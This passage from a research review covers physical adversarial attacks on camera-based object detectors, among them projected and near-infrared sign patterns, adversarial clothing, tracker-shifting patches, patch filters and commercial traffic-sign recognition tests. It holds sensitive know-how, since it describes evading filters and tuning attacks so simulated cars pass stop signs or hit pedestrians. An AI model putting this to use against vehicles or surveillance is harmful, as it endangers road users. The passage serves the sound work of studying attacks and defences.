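Ambient light limits the method. At a distance of 2 metres, the projector added about 800 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) of white light to the sign. If the ambient light is 120 lux, the brightest cells receive 920 lux and the darkest 120, a ratio of almost 8 to 1. At 600 lux, the ratio is only 2.3 to 1. On a sunny day, with about 18,000 lux, it is 1.04 to 1, and the pattern practically disappears.

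Lovisotto and colleagues measured the effect indoors, at distances of 1 to 12 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign when the pattern was made for that detector.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% |
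| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% |

Sunrise or sunset on a clear day provides roughly 400 lux, so the attack is limited to dusk, dawn, very dark days and dim interiors. Transfer between detectors was even more sensitive to light. The pattern made for YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4 percent of frames at 120 lux, but in only 4 percent at 180 lux.

In an outdoor test shortly before sunset, a car approached the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour with its headlights on. The researchers reused the patterns they had made indoors for 120 lux. As the car moved from about 18 to 7 metres away, both detectors missed the sign in over 77 percent of frames. This is good evidence that a pattern prepared in advance can work against a moving camera in dim light, though the car was slow and the projector stood close to the sign.

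Another drawback of visible projections is that people can see them. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which the human eye cannot see, and some car cameras have no filter to block it. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used this light to change how traffic signs look to the camera but not to a person. They report success rates of up to 100 percent in physical tests, some of which involved a vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres per hour.

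Zimmer and colleagues also used a fixed pattern. They ran a random search in simulation that changed parts of the pattern and kept the changes that worsened the model's scores. This required no gradients, but it did require querying the model many times before the attack. An infrared filter would block the pattern but make the camera less useful in the dark. They propose software that detects such patterns instead, and they informed several car and sensor manufacturers of their findings.

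### The loop and its delay

A live physical cloak would go further than any of these systems and respond to each new situation with a suitable pattern. For a person wearing a screen or standing in a projector's beam, it would have to repeat these steps:

1. A camera or another sensor observes the scene.
2. Software estimates where the target camera is and how the display looks from there.
3. The software computes a new pattern or selects a stored one.
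4. The screen or projector shows the pattern.
5. The target camera records the pattern before the scene has changed too much.

In the parked-car test, a person did the first two steps by eye. The robot car used lidar for them. Both then selected a stored pattern, which takes almost no time. Computing one takes much longer: the live overlay attack of Wu and colleagues needed an average of 306 milliseconds to create one false box. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves

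1.5 m/s × 0.306 s = 0.459 m, or about 46 centimetres.

A projector that aimed a 40-centimetre pattern at the person's old position would miss them completely. It could aim at a predicted position instead, but that works only while the person keeps walking in the same direction.

A worn screen moves with its wearer, so the 46 centimetres matter less. At a distance of 5 metres, moving that far across the camera's view changes the direction to the camera by only about 5 degrees, which a pattern trained with EOT should tolerate. Turning is harder to deal with, because someone who turns a quarter circle in one second turns about 28 degrees in 306 milliseconds, and by then part of the screen may face away from the camera.

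A trained generator can make the computation much faster. In *DynamicPAE*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network that takes 12 milliseconds to turn a picture of the current scene into a patch to hide a person. They built a physical prototype by connecting the network to a camera and a display. Like the generators for video streams, the network computes no gradients during the attack.

The computation is only part of the delay. The next table assumes that both cameras run at 30 frames per second and the screen refreshes 60 times per second. It leaves out the time needed to estimate the target's view and any further delay in the camera or screen electronics.

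| Stage | Iterative attack | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's camera delivers a frame | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Computer produces the pattern | 306 ms | 12 ms |
| Screen shows it | up to 17 ms | up to 17 ms |
| Target camera takes its next frame | up to 33 ms | up to 33 ms |
| Total | up to 389 ms | up to 95 ms |
| Distance walked at 1.5 m/s | 58 cm | 14 cm |

Faster computing therefore cannot remove the delay entirely. Changing the pattern too often also causes problems. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their camera needed several frames to settle on a stable colour after the projection changed. At 120 lux, its exposure time was 33 milliseconds, as long as a frame at 30 frames per second. If the pattern changes during an exposure, the camera records a blend of the old and new patterns. Projections work best in dim light, where cameras use long exposures, so a pattern that changes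 with every frame might never appear in the recording as intended.

### Computing a gradient without the target's image

An attack on a digital stream has the frame that the detector will receive. A physical attacker normally does not. Let p be the displayed pattern, y the frame that the target camera records and L the detector's loss. The gradient for the pattern is then

∂L/∂p = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂p

The first factor describes how changes in the frame affect the detector. Calculating it exactly requires both the model and the frame. The second factor describes how changes on the display affect the frame, and it depends on the whole capture chain, from the viewing angle to the camera's image processing. The attacker has to estimate both factors, usually from a second camera in a different place.

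If the attacker misestimates the pattern's position in the target's frame, a change meant to help the attack can weaken it. Suppose the attacker calculates that alternating bright and dark stripes, each one pixel wide in that frame, would hide a person. If the estimated position is off by one pixel across the stripes, every bright stripe appears where the calculation called for a dark one. Larger patches of colour tolerate such an error much better, but they benefit less from a fresh calculation for each frame. Even a perfect position estimate would not be enough, because different cameras record the same colours differently.

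Hu, Liu and colleagues prepared their generator for this uncertainty by training it on randomly altered copies of the scene, so its input did not exactly match what the target detector received. At first the generator tended to produce the same patch for every scene. The researchers attribute this to the random variations in training, which make the gradients so noisy that they contain little information about any particular scene. To encourage the generator to use its input, they added a second task, reproducing the part of the picture that the patch covers.

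In digital tests, their patches lowered average precision by an average of 58.8 percent, about twice the drop from fixed patches and 1.3 times the drop from an iterative attack that optimised a new patch for each image. This suggests that adapting to the scene can be worthwhile and does not require computing new gradients for each scene, at least for an attacker who has the target detector during training.

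### How close recent work comes to a complete loop

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, use a real projector and camera to optimise an adversarial patch. Their system, PAPLA, projects the patch onto an object, photographs the result, uses the photo to update the patch and projects it again. The photo includes the effects of the surface, the light and the camera, so the attacker does not have to simulate them.

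In a laboratory, this reduced YOLOv3's confidence in a small stop sign from about 1 to 0 and its confidence in a toy car to 0.16. Printed patches from the same attack method left the scores at 1.00 and 0.96. Outdoors, YOLOv4 stopped detecting a real parked car that it had first detected with a confidence of 0.95. Confidence in a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39, so current Ultralytics software would still show the detection at its default threshold of 0.25. The scores went up and down during the outdoor runs, so the final score depends partly on when the attacker stops.

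The laboratory results also depended heavily on distance. Over 81 runs with the toy car, the median fall in confidence was 0.65 percent at 0.5 metres, 15.91 percent at 1 metre and 76.53 percent at 1.5 metres. The attack was therefore most effective near the limit of the detector's range, since the detector missed the toy car beyond 1.5 metres even without a projection.

PAPLA comes close to a complete loop because it updates the pattern from real camera images while projecting it onto the object. But the images come from the attacker's own camera, and the object has to stay still for many rounds of projecting and photographing. Biton and colleagues say the method does not work on moving objects because the projector cannot adjust the patch to their movement in real time. They recommend printed patches instead.

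One search of the preprint server arXiv for work since January 2025 found no demonstration that uses gradients computed during the attack to hide a moving person or vehicle from a separate camera. It did find *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), which adapts the size and position of a patch to each image by repeatedly querying the detector. The attack suppressed detection in 77.5 percent of its tests, but an attacker facing a surveillance camera normally can't see the detector's output.

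The search did not cover news reports, other websites or other research databases, so a demonstration of the complete loop may exist elsewhere.

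## What trackers and patch filters do to an attack

Most of the success rates given so far measure a detector's output on single frames. In a car or a surveillance system, other software usually processes that output before the car brakes or an alarm sounds. A tracker links boxes from frame to frame and fills short gaps in detection. The system's owner can also add a filter that looks for adversarial patches and covers them before the frame reaches the detector.

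### How a tracker bridges gaps

Trackers in driving software mostly repeat the same steps for every frame, as Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*:

1. Predict where each known object will be in the next frame, from its last position and velocity.
2. Match the predicted boxes with the newly detected ones, usually by how much they overlap.
3. Correct the position and velocity of each matched object. The usual method, a Kalman filter, combines the prediction and the detection, with more weight on the one it assumes to be less noisy.
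4. Start a new track once the detector has found an unknown object in H frames in a row.
5. Delete a track once no box has matched it for R frames in a row.

Suppose a person walks across the picture at 5 pixels per frame and the detector misses them for ten frames. The tracker moves its predicted box 50 pixels over those frames. If the next detected box is close to that position, the tracker treats it as the same person, and the gap has no further effect.

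The hit count H screens out brief false detections, and the miss limit R keeps a track through brief detection failures. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames per second, so a track lasts two seconds without a detection. Other systems drop tracks much sooner. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

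### Thirty frames in a row

If a detector misses a person with probability p in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance that it misses the person in n frames in a row is pⁿ. The 57 percent in the table is the success rate of Xu and colleagues' printed T-shirt against YOLOv2.

| Frames missed on average | All 30 frames of one second missed | All 60 frames of two seconds missed |
|---|---|---|
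| 57% | 0.000005% | practically 0% |
| 95% | 21% | 5% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |

By this calculation, the T-shirt would almost never hide its wearer for a full second from an alarm that reacts to a single detection. Even an attack that fails in only one frame in twenty would hide the wearer for that long only about one time in five.

The hit count can help the attacker, however. If the detector finds the wearer in 43 percent of frames, it takes an average of 276 frames, or about nine seconds, to find them in six frames in a row. A shirt that cannot make the tracker drop its wearer might therefore still delay the start of the track, if the person is already wearing it when they enter the picture.

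Real detection failures are correlated across frames. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) point out that a detector tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs, and consecutive frames are very similar. The cause of a miss, such as distance or an awkward angle, is usually still present a thirtieth of a second later.

In one example, a lidar-based detector had followed a car for some time and then missed it in three consecutive time steps, although the car was still there. If the detector normally misses 5 percent of objects, a tracker that assumes independent errors would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9 to 11 percent, because three misses in a row are very unlikely when a car is present. With a model in which misses persist, the estimate would still be 87.5 percent.

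*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes such errors with two states, "detected" and "missed". One parameter sets the overall share of misses, and another sets how long each state lasts on average. If a run of misses lasts m frames on average, the chance that one miss is followed by another is q = 1 − 1/m. An attack that works in 57 percent of frames then has a 0.57 · q²⁹ chance of causing a miss in all 30 frames.

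| Average run of misses | All 30 frames missed |
|---|---|
| 2.3 frames (independent frames) | 0.000005% |
| 10 frames | 2.7% |
| 30 frames | 21% |
| 60 frames | 35% |

When missed frames come in runs of 30, the 57 percent attack hides a person throughout a given second as often as a 95 percent attack does with independent frames. The detections also come in runs, here of about 23 frames, which is long enough to start a track. Correlation therefore makes long disappearances much more likely, but also gives the tracker long periods when the person is easy to follow.

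The clothing tests provide some evidence of this effect. Zhou and colleagues' outfit hid its wearer in 86.2 percent of filmed frames. If the result in each frame were independent of the others, the outfit would work throughout a one-second clip about 1 percent of the time, but it worked throughout 39.6 percent of their clips. Detection can also be patchy without an attack. In *Following the Flow* (2026), several methods for detecting small objects found them in short bursts with frequent gaps. These methods used event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames.

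### Moving a track instead of deleting it

Jia and colleagues argued that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate of over 98 percent to affect a tracker with R = 60. That figure is just 59 divided by 60. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98 percent success rate would fool the detector in all 60 frames of a given run only 30 percent of the time. If failures were correlated, a lower rate could be enough. But they are right that a tracker with a long memory makes most hiding attacks far less effective than frame-by-frame results suggest.

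One proposed attack shifts a car's track. In a few frames, a patch on the car removes its real bounding box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the one the tracker predicted, so the tracker matches it to the car's track and estimates that the car is moving sideways.

Suppose the car's box is 100 pixels wide and the false one is 30 pixels to the left. Their IoU is 0.54, which is enough for a match. If the tracker fully adopts the new position and a speed of 30 pixels per frame, it predicts the car will be 60 pixels to the left in the next frame. The real box would then have an IoU of only 0.25 with the predicted box. The tracker may still recover, but a second or third altered frame pushes the prediction further away.

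Once the real box no longer matches the old track, that track keeps drifting for up to R frames, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it H times. With the recommended settings, the false track lasts two seconds and the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds. A parked car that seems to move into the lane could cause an emergency stop. The opposite attack, which makes a car ahead seem to leave the lane, has only 0.2 seconds to work, during which a vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour travels less than 3 metres.

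Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving clips with YOLOv3. They counted an attack as successful if the car's real box matched no existing track after the attack stopped. Success took two to three altered frames on average, and with three the success rate was nearly 100 percent. An attack that only hid the car succeeded at most about 25 percent of the time unless it lasted for R frames. The experiment was entirely digital, and they computed a separate pattern for each altered frame.

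The attack did much worse when Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated it for *ControlLoc*. It succeeded 24.8 percent of the time on three detectors and 8.3 percent on YOLOX. Often the false box did not appear, or the real one did not disappear. This may explain much of the difference, because the original results describe what happens once the patch has fooled the detector in two or three frames.

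Ma and colleagues designed a new version of the attack. Its training first removes the real box and creates a false one, then adjusts the false box's position and shape. It succeeded in 98.1 percent of digital tests. They also printed patches 74 centimetres square, fixed them to the back of a real car and filmed it. The detector and tracker from Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, lost the correct match in 77.5 percent of the videos, and never did so without a patch. There were only five videos for each combination of light, direction and goal, and the attackers knew the detector. Still, the result shows that a printed pattern can mislead a tracker without having to hide an object for 60 frames.

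### From missed detections to missed stop signs

A lost track matters to a driver only if it changes what the car does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) investigated whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car drive past the sign. Their test combined real recordings with a simulated car:

1. They printed full-size signs with the attack patterns and filmed them from the roadway with a phone, at distances from 45 to 4 metres.
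2. They ran the detectors on the videos and calculated how often each one found the sign in nine distance bands.
3. As the simulated car approached a sign, their software dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for that distance.
4. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a route planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers against YOLOv2. In the main test, with ten runs at each of three speeds from 40 to 56 kilometres per hour, no attack made the car cross the stop line. Yet four of the five had success rates between 41.0 and 71.2 percent against the detector alone.

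Those detector-level rates overstate the effect of the stickers, because they are plain averages over the nine distance bands and the detectors often missed even an unaltered sign from far away. Calculated the same way, YOLOv2's miss rate would be 66.4 percent for an unaltered sign, compared with 71.2 percent for the sign with stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the sign with stickers slightly more often than the unaltered one.

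The next table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv5 missed the sign. The original attack is one published in 2022.

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
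| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 56 kilometres per hour, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The original attack hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 metres, but the detector found it in most frames between 20 and 25 metres, so the tracker had a stable track in time for the car to brake.

Wang and colleagues redesigned the training to reflect this. They used only distances at which detecting the sign can still affect whether the car stops in time, and they changed how often each sign size appeared. Earlier attacks treated all sizes in a range as equally common, but a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames of a small, distant sign. For example, the sign doubles in size between 40 and 20 metres and again between 20 and 10 metres, but the second doubling takes half as long.

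With both changes, the car crossed the stop line in about 70 percent of runs on average. The rates against YOLOv5 were 10 percent at 40 kilometres per hour, 80 percent at 48 and 100 percent at 56. Higher speeds help the attacker because the car has to start braking further away, where the sign is easier to hide. The 10 percent rate also required a smoothness penalty.

Whether the earlier attacks cause no violations depends on the tracker and braking settings. When Wang and colleagues set the tracker to delete a sign after five missed detections and the car to brake gently, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 50 percent of runs at the highest speed. With the strongest braking, it caused none under any of the three tracker settings they tried. Some commercial cars keep signs in memory for much longer than these trackers do.

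The earlier T-shirt attack also did better than the sign attacks. In simulations based on videos with the pattern added digitally, the car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47 percent of runs, and in 82 percent after the redesign.

The method dropped detections independently within each distance band, but real misses tend to come in runs, so a real tracker might lose the sign more often than the simulated one did. The experiment also simulated only one system, and Wang and colleagues left tests on commercial cars to future work.

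### Removing the patch before detection

A tracker can fill in missed detections only if the detector finds the object at some point. A patch filter is meant to restore the missing detections. In *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) present Themis, a filter designed to run fast enough for live video.

It relies on a side effect of many patches. To influence the whole output from a small area, a patch usually produces very strong values in the detector's first layer, all close together. In ordinary pictures, the strongest values are more scattered. Themis uses this difference as follows:

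1. Find small regions that contain many of the first layer's highest values.
2. Cover one of these regions and run the detector again. Repeat this for each region.
3. If covering one particular region changes the result while covering any of the others does not, treat that region as the patch.
4. Keep it covered and use the detector's new output.

Because this check runs the detector several times, applying it to every frame took 3.3 times as long as ordinary detection in simulations of a specialised processor. Themis therefore performs the full check on only one frame in ten, called a key frame. For the frames in between, it estimates how the pixels have moved (optical flow) and moves the mask to match. If the shirt print moves 4 pixels to the right, so does the mask. The detector then runs once on the covered frame.

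This averages 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.23 times the normal work, not counting the optical flow. Han and colleagues measured an overhead of 15.5 to 25 percent, depending on the detector. They save further work on key frames by recalculating only the part of the picture that the mask affects. A faster mode also reuses the detector's intermediate results from the key frame, shifted by the optical flow, and runs only the last part of the network. On a small programmable chip, the standard mode processed 22 frames per second and the faster mode 35, compared with 24 for a detector without the filter.

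Han and colleagues tested the Themis filter on videos from Xu and colleagues' T-shirt experiments. Without the filter, YOLOv2 detected the wearer 4.4 percent of the time in the standard mode and 4.8 percent in the faster one. With it, the rate rose above 93.8 percent, even though the print was moving and creasing. The rates without the filter are surprisingly low, given that the shirt worked in only 57 percent of frames in its original test. The published videos may have been ones in which the shirt worked especially well.

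A filter that checks only key frames may not find a patch for up to nine frames, or 0.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, if the person carrying it steps into the picture just after a key frame.

### Eleven defences in one test

Developers usually test filters on their own choice of patches and detectors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences, not including Themis, under the same conditions, with 94 patches, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. The table shows the average precision in detecting people, averaged over all detectors, for the nine defences in the main digital test.

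| Defence | What it looks for | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 |
| NutNet | Areas that differ from ordinary images, judged by a generative model | 76.53 |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit the rest of the scene | 76.12 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, with a detector trained to find them | 75.94 |
| LGS | Areas with abrupt changes between pixels | 71.58 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patches, as an extra class in a detector | 63.12 |
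| SAC | The outline of a patch | 60.88 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense, irregular detail | 58.85 |
| Z-Mask | Unusually strong values inside the network | 56.71 |
| DIFFender | Differences from ordinary images, judged by a diffusion model | 56.23 |

The best defences more than doubled the average precision. But PAD took about 30 seconds per image, roughly 900 times the frame budget, and even NutNet took 71 milliseconds, more than twice the budget. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet restored the most detections even though its accuracy in locating patches was only average. A filter does not need to outline the patch precisely, as long as it covers enough of the patch and leaves enough of the person visible.

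Zheng and colleagues then took 540 frames of 30 printed patches with an iPhone 16 Pro. They varied the distance from 3 to 9 metres, used five levels of light and turned the patches up to 90 degrees either way. The patches became less effective with distance and in brighter light, and the defences worked better in brighter light.

The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with average precision 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles. The attack is also strongest when the patch faces the camera, so the drop does not necessarily mean that filters have trouble finding a patch from the front.

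PAD ranked second on image files but did worse than many of the other defences in physical tests with a camera. It found and covered the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and covered them too, which hid them from the detector as the attacker intended. Most of the other defences that did well digitally also did well physically, though 540 frames spread over so many conditions are too few to rank them precisely.

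Filters can also fail because a pattern or picture differs from their training data. SAC raised average precision to only 4.17 against the clothing pattern of Wu, Lim and colleagues, and to 34.27 against that of Xu and colleagues. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which included neither pattern, the scores rose to 71.29 and 64.47. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), PAD often missed patches in high-resolution driving images, and NAPGuard's precision in locating them was 50 percent lower than on the INRIA pedestrian photos, its training data.

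Natural-looking patches, such as ones that resemble a dog, were the hardest to filter out, and most defences improved the results against them only slightly. But these patches were also weak attacks. Average precision stayed above 70 without any defence, so there was less to restore.

### When the attacker knows the filter

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows how a filter works trains the patch with a penalty for whatever the filter detects. The penalty may also weaken the patch, so a test has to measure both how often the filter still works and how often the attack would succeed without the filter.

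Han and colleagues tried this on Themis with photos from ImageNet. They penalised strong values in the first layer, which Themis uses to find patches. At the highest penalty, the patches were slightly harder to find, and Themis restored the correct result in 82.0 percent of cases, down from 85.8 percent with ordinary patches. But the attack's success rate also dropped, to 7.9 percent.

The older LGS filter did much worse. Training the patch with a smoothness penalty lowered the filter's recovery rate from 59.1 to 19.8 percent, while the attack remained effective. Most makers of printed patches already use such a penalty so that cameras can reproduce the pattern, so they may defeat this type of filter unintentionally.

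Zheng and colleagues found similar differences, which they present only in a chart. Adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, while PAD remained fairly robust. Patches trained to avoid Jedi or Z-Mask became weaker, much as those made to avoid Themis did. DIFFender was harder to bypass than NutNet because its output is partly random, which makes its gradients less useful to an attacker. The more resistant defenses have drawbacks for live cameras, since PAD is far too slow for video, and Jedi, Z-Mask and DIFFender restored the fewest detections in the ordinary test.

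Surviving one adaptive attack is also weak evidence of safety. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to a complex model that is hard to optimise against, but another attacker might find a better method. The Themis test used still photos with digital patches and only one kind of penalty, so it does not show how well the filter would work against a shirt designed to evade it on video.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for patches within assumed limits on size and number. ObjectSeeker, one of two that Zheng and colleagues tested, restored YOLOv3's average precision to 69.16 against a single patch per image, compared with 87.42 for NutNet. Han and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker needs more than 100 runs of the detector per image, which makes it too slow for most live video.

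When a tracker follows the detector, a filter does not have to restore every frame. Suppose the filter recovers a person only on key frames, one in every ten, and the detector misses the person in the nine frames between. A tracker with R = 60 would keep an existing track indefinitely, but one with R = 6, Apollo's setting in the stop-sign simulations, would delete it before the next key frame.

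## Tests of sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) software reads road signs through a car's camera and shows them on the dashboard. Researchers had rarely tested their attacks on it in commercial cars. The few earlier tests each covered one car model, sometimes unidentified, and tried each attack only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using three published hiding attacks against four car models. Only two of the 30 combinations they tried succeeded.

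### Four cars on a rooftop

The three attacks were RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). At the time, they were the only hiding attacks whose printed patterns had fooled detectors other than the ones used to compute them. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5 percent for RP2 (63.5 percent published), 84.5 percent for SIB (60.5 percent published) and 98.7 percent for FTE (98.8 percent published). Poor reproductions are therefore unlikely to explain the later failures.

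An outsider has no access to the detector in a commercial car, so these were all transfer attacks. The researchers computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for stop signs and six for 25 mph speed limit signs.

The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars they tested. They published a list of five models, four of which they had tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Of the tested cars, labelled C1 to C4, C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both. Six patterns and these five recognition functions make 30 combinations.

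The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver started each run about 50 metres from the sign and approached it at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit there. Each combination had three runs. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

The dashboards do not show what the detector finds in each frame. The three cars that read speed limits display a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign, because the limit applies from that point. The display has to show a stop sign before the car reaches it. In this system-level test, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

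| Attack | Transfer success rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The only two successes were the RP2 pattern computed on Faster R-CNN and the SIB pattern computed on YOLOv5. Both worked against C2's stop-sign function in all three runs, but both attacks failed every time when the surrogates were swapped. None of the six speed-limit patterns worked on C2. FTE, which had the highest published rate and had once fooled an unidentified commercial car, failed on all four.

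The fall from 51.6 to 6.67 percent reflects both a move from mostly academic detectors to commercial products and a change in what counts as a trial. RP2's 18.9 percent, for example, is the share of video frames in which outdoor stickers hid a sign from Faster R-CNN, while the new rate is measured over complete approaches to a sign. A pattern that hides a sign in half of the frames would probably fail in nearly every approach.

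Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the TSR-equipped cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because they counted the total sales of all five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one model represents its whole brand.

### What three runs can show

The researchers did not calculate the statistical significance of single combinations, because all three runs had the same outcome and the variance was therefore zero. But an exact confidence limit does not require any variance. If an attack has a true success rate p and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails three times in a row is (1 − p)³. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with three failures at 95 percent confidence:

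p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

An attack that works 63 percent of the time would still fail in three out of three runs one time in 20. Similarly, three successes in three runs show only that the true success rate is probably above 37 percent. After 30 failures in 30 runs, the upper limit on the true success rate would be 9.5 percent.

Pooling several patterns gives tighter limits on the success rate. C1 displayed the stop sign in all 18 runs, so the average success rate of the six patterns against it is probably below 15 percent. This again assumes independent runs, although runs with the same car and pattern on the same afternoon are close to repeats. The runs also provide little evidence about rain, dusk or higher speeds.

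More runs would have been hard to arrange. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, because someone had to change the signs and drive back to the start each time. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

### A memory for signs

While looking for reasons for the low success rate, the researchers found that some of the cars remember signs. They tested this as follows:

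1. Park the car and hold up a sign at the roadside in front of it for one or three seconds.
2. Hide the sign and wait for 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. Drive past the place where the sign had been and watch the display.

C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot where the sign had been, and C2's stop-sign display stayed on until the car had passed that spot. These cars evidently store both the type of sign and its location. C1 never retained a sign, even after the shortest wait.

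Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. A typical tracker deletes an object after at most three seconds without a detection, whereas these cars delete a sign once they have driven past it. Nobody tested waits of more than a minute, so the memory may last much longer than that.

### Every moment or any moment

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach. If the car detects the sign even once for long enough to store it, the display will show it at the right time, even if the attack hides the sign for the rest of the approach. An appearing attack only has to work once, because the car will then store the false sign.

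To calculate the effect, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into segments. If a car travelling at speed v needs a time t to store a sign, each segment is v · t long. Let hᵢ be the chance that a hiding attack works in segment i, and aᵢ the chance that an appearing attack does. If the segments are independent, the system-level success rates are

SysHA = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₘ for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ) for appearing attacks

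If an attack always fails in the first of two segments and always works in the second, its average success rate is 50 percent, whether it hides a sign or creates one. At the system level, however, the hiding attack never succeeds and the appearing attack always does. With five segments and a 50 percent chance of success in each, the system-level rates are 3.1 percent for hiding and 96.9 percent for appearing. Wang and colleagues give this difference of 93.8 percentage points as an example of how large the gap can be.

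If hiding and appearing attacks have the same success rates in each segment, hiding is never easier than appearing. SysHA is a product of probabilities, so it cannot exceed the hiding attack's lowest segment rate, while SysAA is at least the appearing attack's highest segment rate.

A patch filter defeats a hiding attack if it restores the sign in just one segment, but it defeats an appearing attack only if it removes the false sign from every segment.

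### Earlier attacks under the new metrics

Wang and colleagues then printed stop-sign attacks, recorded them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and calculated both kinds of success rate. For the transfer results, they averaged over six detectors, including YOLOv8, DETR and Mask R-CNN.

| Attack | Full access, average over distances | Full access, system level | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, system level |
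|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, appearing | 29.1% | 87.6% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

With full access to the detector, RP2 hid the sign completely from more than 25 metres away but only 10 percent of the time between 5 and 10 metres. The average does not show this weakness at close range. SIB's hiding attack looks three times as effective as its appearing attack when measured by the average, but it is only about half as effective at the system level.

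The new metric can also make an improvement look unnecessary. The SIB paper proposed a nested pattern for appearing attacks, whose inner part works from nearby and whose outer part works from further away. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the average success rate rose from 67.6 to 82.8 percent, but the system-level rate rose only from 98.2 to 100 percent, because the simpler pattern already worked at some distance nearly every time the car approached.

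The system-level rates are calculated from recorded video and depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to store a sign. The memory experiment showed that one second is enough but did not test shorter times. The researchers therefore averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach has about two segments if t is 1 second and about 45 if t is 0.05 seconds. An attack that works 90 percent of the time in each segment would succeed at the system level in 81 percent of approaches with two segments and 0.9 percent of those with 45.

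Multiplying the rates also assumes that failures in different segments are unrelated, but real failures tend to cluster. The calculated rates for hiding attacks are therefore probably too low, and so are the calculated differences from one approach to the next. On C2, two patterns worked in every run and the other four never worked.

### How much the memory explains

Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on commercial cars, but their results only partly support this.

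| Car and function | Remembers signs | Successful patterns |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop signs | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop signs | Yes | 2 of 6 |
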